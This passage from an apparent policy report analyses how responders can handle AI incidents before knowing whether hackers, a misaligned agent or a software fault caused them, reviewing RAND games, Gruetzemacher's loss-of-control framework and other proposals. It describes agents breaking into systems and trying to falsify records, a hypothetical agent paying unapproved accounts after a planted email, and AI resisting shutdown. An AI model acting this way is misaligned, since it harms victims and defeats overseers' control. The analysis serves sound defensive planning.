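The co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose count of incidents appears above, argued in TechRadar that the guidance left out the victims. He wrote that none of the outside organizations that agents had reached was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the agencies' intended audience. A hospital with an intruder in its network would find little advice in the ten practices.

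The agencies tell organizations to monitor agents at the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. He also objects that this list omits the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts on other people's systems. A developer that follows the advice to revoke the credentials an agent has used can revoke only those it controls. A victim has to find and cancel the rest, and remove anything else the agent left behind. He advises potential victims to make sure that AI companies know whom to contact.

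Mitiga sells security services to the sort of company that he says the agencies neglected, so he has a commercial reason to find the gap large. He also concedes that one practice calls for developers to notify affected organizations. According to the National Law Review, these include third parties that weren't the agent's final target, and developers should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams. For victims, the event is an intrusion, which 800-61 already covers, and he tells them to report it as one.

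His criticism is strongest on notification. Guidance can't help an organization that doesn't know about the break-in, and a voluntary practice lets the developer decide when to tell it. The agencies don't appear to have answered him, though the November workshop report recorded participants' calls for contracts that require vendors to report incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such a contract helps a company that bought the agent, but Services Australia had no contract for the agent that broke into its website.

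### An agent starts sending money

The definition is hardest to apply when nobody yet knows why the agent acted. Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to compare suppliers' offers and pay approved invoices. One night it starts transferring money to accounts that aren't on the approved list. An email it read that day may have contained hidden instructions from a thief. Or the agent, which was told to cut costs, may have found suppliers that give a discount for early deposits and decided to pay them.

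Under the agencies' definitions, this is a cybersecurity incident with the agent as the target if the thief's email caused the payments, and a control incident if the agent decided to make them on its own. Either way, someone at the company has to stop the payments, call the bank and save the logs. If a thief planted the instructions, the company should also warn everyone whose agents read similar emails and call the police before the money moves on. If the agent acted on its own, the company should also tell the developer, pause other agents that use the same model and ask the suppliers for a refund.

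The bank may help by identifying who owns the accounts. The logs can show that the agent read a suspicious email, but not that the email caused the payments. The agent's explanation isn't reliable evidence either. The agencies recommend having people verify key facts and using models from a different family for cross-checks.

Investigators could replay the night's work with and without the email. If they ran it 20 times each way and the agent sent money in 15 runs with the email and one without it, the email was almost certainly the cause. If the figures were 15 and 14, the agent would probably have sent the money anyway. But AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which participants in the NIST workshop named as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. If the agent would make these payments only once in 10,000 nights, they probably wouldn't occur in either set of runs, and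 investigators still wouldn't know whether the email was the cause.

An incident can also have two causes. The thief's email might have asked for one payment of $5,000, and the agent might then have made forty more that nobody requested. The exclusion of planted instructions does little to settle such a case, and an official could defend either label.

In a sponsored BleepingComputer article, which the news site Lebanon24 summarized in Arabic, an expert at BeyondTrust argued that investigators should ask whose credentials an agent used before asking why it used them. He said they usually can't know an agent's intent during an incident, but they do have its identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells software for managing logins and permissions. But he is right about the order, because the company can cancel the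 agent's access to the bank without knowing whether there is a thief.

The uncertainty could also distort the reports. McGregor observed that companies share information about security problems fairly readily because doing so helps them all, while records of accidents and malfunctions can expose them to product liability claims. A company that can't tell which label is correct will be tempted to say that it was hacked. If that is wrong, NIST may never hear about the incident, and the fault will remain in every other copy of the model.

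Finding the true cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to Brennen. She recommends that every organization write a short-term containment plan before it deploys an AI system, setting out what to do with the system while the cause is being investigated. The manufacturer would have to name in its plan who can cut off the agent's access to the bank at night, and who will pay the suppliers by hand until somebody knows whether it is safe to turn the agent back on.

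## How could a response plan work before the cause is known?

An operator at a power company sees relay settings changing, though nobody on her shift has touched them. The commands come from a valid login. A foreign intelligence service could be sending them with a stolen password, perhaps using an AI system to work faster. The company's AI agent could be sending them without instructions. Or a faulty software update could be restoring old settings to one device after another.

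Her screen looks much the same in all three cases. The evidence that would distinguish them is mostly outside the control room, in the agent's logs, the software supplier's records and whatever the intelligence agencies know. Collecting it takes time. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had broken into its systems until four days after it announced the intrusion.

A plan whose first step is to identify the cause is little use to a responder who doesn't yet know it. She has to act on something else, and what she can safely do depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

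### What a wrong label costs

With three possible causes there are six ways to be wrong.

| Responders assume | The cause is really | Likely cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An attack by people | A misaligned AI system | Police look for a culprit, or a government retaliates against a state that did nothing, while other copies of the model keep running |
| An attack by people | A software fault | Investigators hold sound equipment as evidence, and the repair comes late |
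| A software fault | An attack by people | Engineers repair and restart, and the attackers still have their login |
| A software fault | A misaligned AI system | Engineers restart the system and it acts again |
| A misaligned AI system | An attack by people | Customers switch off a sound product, and the attackers gain time |
| A misaligned AI system | A software fault | Customers switch off a sound product while the bad update keeps spreading |

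The most dangerous mistake is to retaliate against a state for something an AI system did, because nobody can undo a military strike. The most likely mistake is probably to treat a misaligned AI system as a fault, since faults are common and engineers normally respond to them by repairing and restarting systems, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

Early statements from the people involved won't establish the cause, because a government whose hackers were caught could blame a runaway AI agent, and a company whose AI agent misbehaved could blame hackers.

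Fortunately, the operator can make her most urgent decision without choosing among the three causes. Suppose that running the substations by hand for a week costs $2 million and prevents a second blackout, which would cost $30 million. If *p* is the chance that returning to automatic control now would lead to that blackout, a week of manual work is worth the money when

*p* × 30 > 2

which means when *p* is above about 7%. An engineer who is 90% sure that a bad update is to blame, and who expects either of the other causes to strike again, should still wait. He can add the chance of an attacker to the chance of a misaligned agent, because both would use the restored connection.

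A minister considering sanctions has to know which cause was responsible, so she can't add together the probabilities of the possible causes. She also needs to be far surer than the engineer responding to the incident.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND has used a series of games called "Day After AGI" to test how senior officials might handle this uncertainty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a hypothetical AI system that could match people at every intellectual task, though researchers disagree about the definition. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the one closest to the power company's problem.

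Each game lasts two hours. The players take the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They learn that a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. After the players debate what to do, the story jumps forward a week. They learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide, and have begun taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

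RAND ran the game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while in another, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

In every run the players argued about who was responsible, because their preferred response depended on the answer, and a government can hardly mobilize against China while asking for its cooperation. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks.

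The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps that would make sense whatever the cause. These included strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. None of these steps requires blaming anyone. The term "no-regret" is a little generous, though, because isolating a data center could cut a hospital off from its records when the cause was only a bad update.

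Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed the players toward more aggressive and disruptive action. That is reasonable if it means unplugging equipment, but alarming if it means confronting a nuclear power.

The players wanted many things that the government didn't have. They doubted that it could shut down selected vehicles, robots or control systems, because it would have to work with the companies that make and run them, some of them abroad. They wanted a way to analyze an AI model quickly, trace its owner and tell an accident from an intentional attack. They also wanted secure communications, backups for essential services and a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI agent. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the game.

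The game is better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. Its scenario was far more severe than any real incident of 2026. A briefing told the players the cause after a week, so they never had to find it themselves or deal with the consequences of a wrong guess. RAND could test how players handle a wrong guess by telling some groups, after they had recommended a response to China, that the cause was a faulty update.

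A future game could also combine causes. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and starts a pandemic. The scenario also involved state and non-state actors, so an official who insisted on a single cause would have struggled with it.

Officials can also stall when the cause is known. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on similar games they ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty in each. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so their intent was clear. The players still spent time debating what they faced instead of responding, because nobody had agreed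 in advance how bad the attacks had to get before they became a national crisis. The players wanted thresholds for this. A government can agree on such thresholds before anything happens, because they don't depend on identifying the cause.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) sets out in unusual detail which response suits which cause. It mainly addresses catastrophes much larger than a blackout in one town.

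He starts from the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, so governments have to invest beforehand to prevent the situation. His examples are robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorization, and power systems that staff can physically shut down regardless of what the software does. Such investments could make some impossible cases merely extremely costly, and a response plan might then work.

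He divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally tries to undermine human control. In accidental loss of control, the cause is how systems and institutions fit together. People may have relied on AI for so long that they can't collectively decide to switch it off. Many AI systems may react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene, or coordinate in ways nobody planned and use up electricity or money that others need.

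The response to both has two steps. Containment means cutting off what an AI system needs to keep operating, such as data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Threat neutralization means removing the danger before lifting containment, since otherwise the incident starts again.

Gruetzemacher grades incidents by how much disruption the containment would justify:

- **Class 0** justifies local measures, up to shutting down one data center.
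- **Class 1** justifies significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as shutting down whole cloud regions or parts of the network.
- **Class 2** justifies widespread emergency shutdowns, including electricity, which could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

He would keep Class 2 for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its future. In general, he thinks the damage that triggers a class of containment should be about as large as the damage the containment would do. The rule works if officials are sure what they are facing. But if a network shutdown would cost $1 billion and there is an even chance that the loss of control is real, the incident would have to threaten more than $2 billion in damage to justify the shutdown.

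For accidental cases he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, parts of a power grid disconnect when its frequency is abnormal, and reactors shut down when a safety limit is exceeded. He thinks circuit-breakers suit accidents because the trouble stops once the systems are separated. Engineers can then investigate and reconnect them.

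For adversarial cases he recommends escalation, adapted from the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. Officials authorize increasingly severe steps, with higher authorities approving the harsher ones, and keep each step in place until they have verified that the AI system is contained. An adversary adapts and works against the response, so it could resume after a quick reset. He argues that society could introduce circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, while escalation needs legal and national security arrangements that are much harder to obtain.

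His summary and main text don't quite agree on the largest cases. In the summary he lists international shutdowns as Class 2 circuit-breakers, but in the main text he explains that automatic cut-offs generally don't suit Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much harm. The main text is more sensible, since a sensor shouldn't be able to turn off a continent's electricity.

### The old division inside AI planning

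Gruetzemacher has largely rebuilt the hazard–threat division inside AI planning. His accidental cases resemble hazards and use safeguards from engineers, while his adversarial cases resemble threats and use doctrine from Cold War strategists. American emergency planning grew out of nearly the same two professions.

Gruetzemacher draws the dividing line differently, however. FEMA and the British Cabinet Office look for a person who intended harm, so they would usually class a misaligned AI system as an accident. Gruetzemacher looks at whether the AI system itself works against human control, so he counts one that resists shutdown as an adversary even if no person meant any harm. His distinction suits responders better because it helps them judge whether to expect the source to come back.

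Gruetzemacher's pairing of causes with responses is less convincing. A stock exchange's automatic cut-off responds to the price, so it can halt trading before anyone knows whether investors have panicked, a trader has mistyped an order or somebody is manipulating the market. An automatic cut-off could also stop an adversarial AI system at night, while the officials who authorize escalation are asleep. Gruetzemacher allows this only in extreme circumstances, with very high thresholds. His objection to a quick reset is sound, but a utility could trigger the cut-off automatically without resetting it quickly.

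He comes close to this himself. He suggests that after a cut-off, systems return in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have verified that the threat is gone. Many of his containment measures are also the same for both causes. At Class 0 he would isolate an adversarial system and sandbox an accidental one, but in practice both could mean disconnecting it from the network. At Class 1 he lists splitting up networks and restricting computing power for both. The responses differ in who gives the order and when somebody may reverse it.

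He acknowledges that the two types can overlap. In what he calls "emergent autonomous dynamics", AI systems deeply embedded in infrastructure coordinate in ways that look like the work of an adversary, although no system has a strategy. He classifies this as accidental loss of control.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are hard to classify. They joined in through one another's messages, which fits his description of unplanned coordination, but they also tried to falsify records, which fits his description of an adversary. Unplanned coordination calls for a quick reset, while an adversary calls for waiting until someone has verified the fix. Calling the behavior accidental in early July would have supported the decision that OpenAI got wrong.

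Gruetzemacher leaves detecting and verifying an incident out of his framework. He concedes that telling the two types apart at that stage is very important and that he hasn't worked out how to do it. He also says the response should still work when detection is poor, but this is difficult if the response depends on the type. An official with only his framework wouldn't know which type of response to use during the first hours.

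### Do the other proposals need to know the cause?

Some proposals need less information about the cause than Gruetzemacher's, and some need more.

RAND's 2025 report on preparing for loss of control, by Somani and colleagues, describes the same shortage of thresholds that the European officials noticed. AI companies' safety frameworks differ on when to escalate, and nobody has defined when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report recommends shared criteria for detecting a loss of control, escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly, and rapid, flexible containment measures. It also warns that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

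A responder using that plan has to know that an AI system has escaped oversight, but doesn't need to know whether it is adversarial. The power company's operator would still have to rule out a human attacker and a faulty update before the plan clearly applied. Rapid containment would help her sooner if she didn't have to identify the cause first.

Apollo Research's playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of the loss instead. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and could put an economic value on 12 of them. They then looked for the US government's threshold for a nationally significant event. A 2011 assessment led by the Department of Homeland Security had set it at $100 million in direct losses for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted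 the higher figure for inflation, to about $1.4 billion.

In this scheme, anything below that line is a "Deviation". A "Bounded" loss of control is above it but can still be contained, though at great cost. A "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be. The boundaries are not exact.

A dollar threshold can be applied before the cause is known, but it has other weaknesses. An AI system that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would exceed the 2011 threshold for attacks on physical infrastructure several times over, even after adjusting for inflation, yet Stix and colleagues would call it a Deviation. The total damage is also unknown in the first hours, so the plan would need a measure that officials can count at once, such as homes without power. The scheme is meant to rate persistence separately from severity, but Stix and colleagues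 used the same economic estimate for both because the published scenarios contained so little information about persistence. Persistence, the feature that best distinguishes an adaptive AI system from an ordinary fault, therefore has no separate measure.

Their preventive advice doesn't depend on knowing the cause. They distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and expect malfunctions to happen occasionally even if researchers solve misalignment. So they concentrate on where a company uses an AI system, what the system can reach and what it is permitted to do. An agent that can't reach the relays can't change them, whether it is misaligned, malfunctioning or stolen.

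The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning levels, an idea borrowed from intelligence agencies. Level 0 is normal. At Level 1, signs such as deception or avoiding shutdown appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, several signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large.

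These levels describe how worrying AI behavior has become in general, like a forecast for the hurricane season rather than a warning about one storm. Assigning a level depends heavily on knowing the cause of earlier incidents, because someone must already have established that they came from the AI systems themselves. Borderline cases are also hard to grade. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the attempted concealment and the harm to a real company suggest Level 4. The level could still help the operator indirectly. If it has been at 4 for months, she should take the possibility of a misaligned agent more seriously than if it had been at 1.

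Wasil and colleagues wanted a separate government plan for each AI scenario, with triggers and regular drills, but choosing among those plans requires knowing the cause. They also recommended a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency. The operator could call it before she knew the cause, and the staff could tell her which developer to contact. The hotline would probably be the cheapest item on any of these lists.

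### Four ways to plan

One option is to treat every such event as a hazard until somebody proves otherwise. Jackson (2026) makes much of the case for this in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how their failures will interact. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Most incidents will probably come from this kind of carelessness, and a company is more likely to give its logs to an accident investigator than to a detective.

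The drawback is that accident crews stop work when the fault seems to have stopped. Jackson also includes harm that people or AI systems cause intentionally, and he draws lessons from civil defense and from the preparations against terrorism after September 11. He makes a better case for resilience against every cause than for the hazard label.

Treating the event as a threat would avoid the hasty restart. Responders would assume that the source might return, keep the systems isolated and look for other ways in. If the cause is only a bad update, they lose some time and money. But a threat response also includes a search for an enemy. Intelligence agencies may not share information that the utility needs. The developer may start talking through its lawyers when engineers want to ask how the model works. And if no human culprit exists, officials who expect one may keep looking or blame a state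 that wasn't involved.

A government could instead create a third category, as the American agencies did with the control incident. It can then name a lead agency, train people, collect contacts at AI companies and count incidents properly. These steps help before and after an incident, but during the first hours the third label makes sorting harder, because there are six ways to mislabel an incident instead of two. China's emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes, which are much easier to tell apart from other emergencies.

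The remaining option is to run the hazard and threat responses together until the cause is known. American cyber policy already directs agencies to help the victim and pursue the intruder at the same time, and the players in RAND's games were trying something similar with their no-regret steps. The power company would isolate its control network, bring in engineers to repair the damage, save the logs, and call the software supplier, the AI developer and the police.

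Running both responses at once would cost more than choosing one, and a small utility may not have enough people for both. The two responses can also conflict, because engineers want to wipe and restart a computer that investigators want to keep untouched. Copying its contents first would usually satisfy both, but it takes time while people are without power. If the intruder is a person, calling the AI developer could also spread the news before the police are ready.

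Planners can settle many of these conflicts in advance by asking whether a step can be undone. Isolating a network is disruptive but reversible, so an operator should have authority to do it at once, or a circuit breaker could do it automatically. Military retaliation can't be undone, and a public accusation is very hard to undo, so both should wait for attribution. Returning to automatic control needs a separate rule, because it could cause a second blackout that engineers can't undo by disconnecting the system again.

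The plan also needs a trigger that staff can see, and a good one would be something regaining access after somebody cut it off. This usually separates adaptive sources from simple faults, and staff don't have to tell a hacker from an AI agent. A scheduled program that keeps reapplying a bad setting would cause a false alarm, and a patient intruder might not set off the trigger. But a false alarm would create some manual work, and if the trigger missed an intruder, the company could still isolate its network for other reasons, such as the number of homes without power.

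If nobody ever finds the cause, the hardest decision is when to end containment. Gruetzemacher observes that indefinite containment would be a sure way to keep an AI system contained, but the power company can't pay people to run its substations by hand forever. A quiet month under manual control doesn't prove much either, because the intruder had nothing to act on. The company would learn more by reconnecting one small substation, separated from the others, and having engineers watch it for a few weeks.
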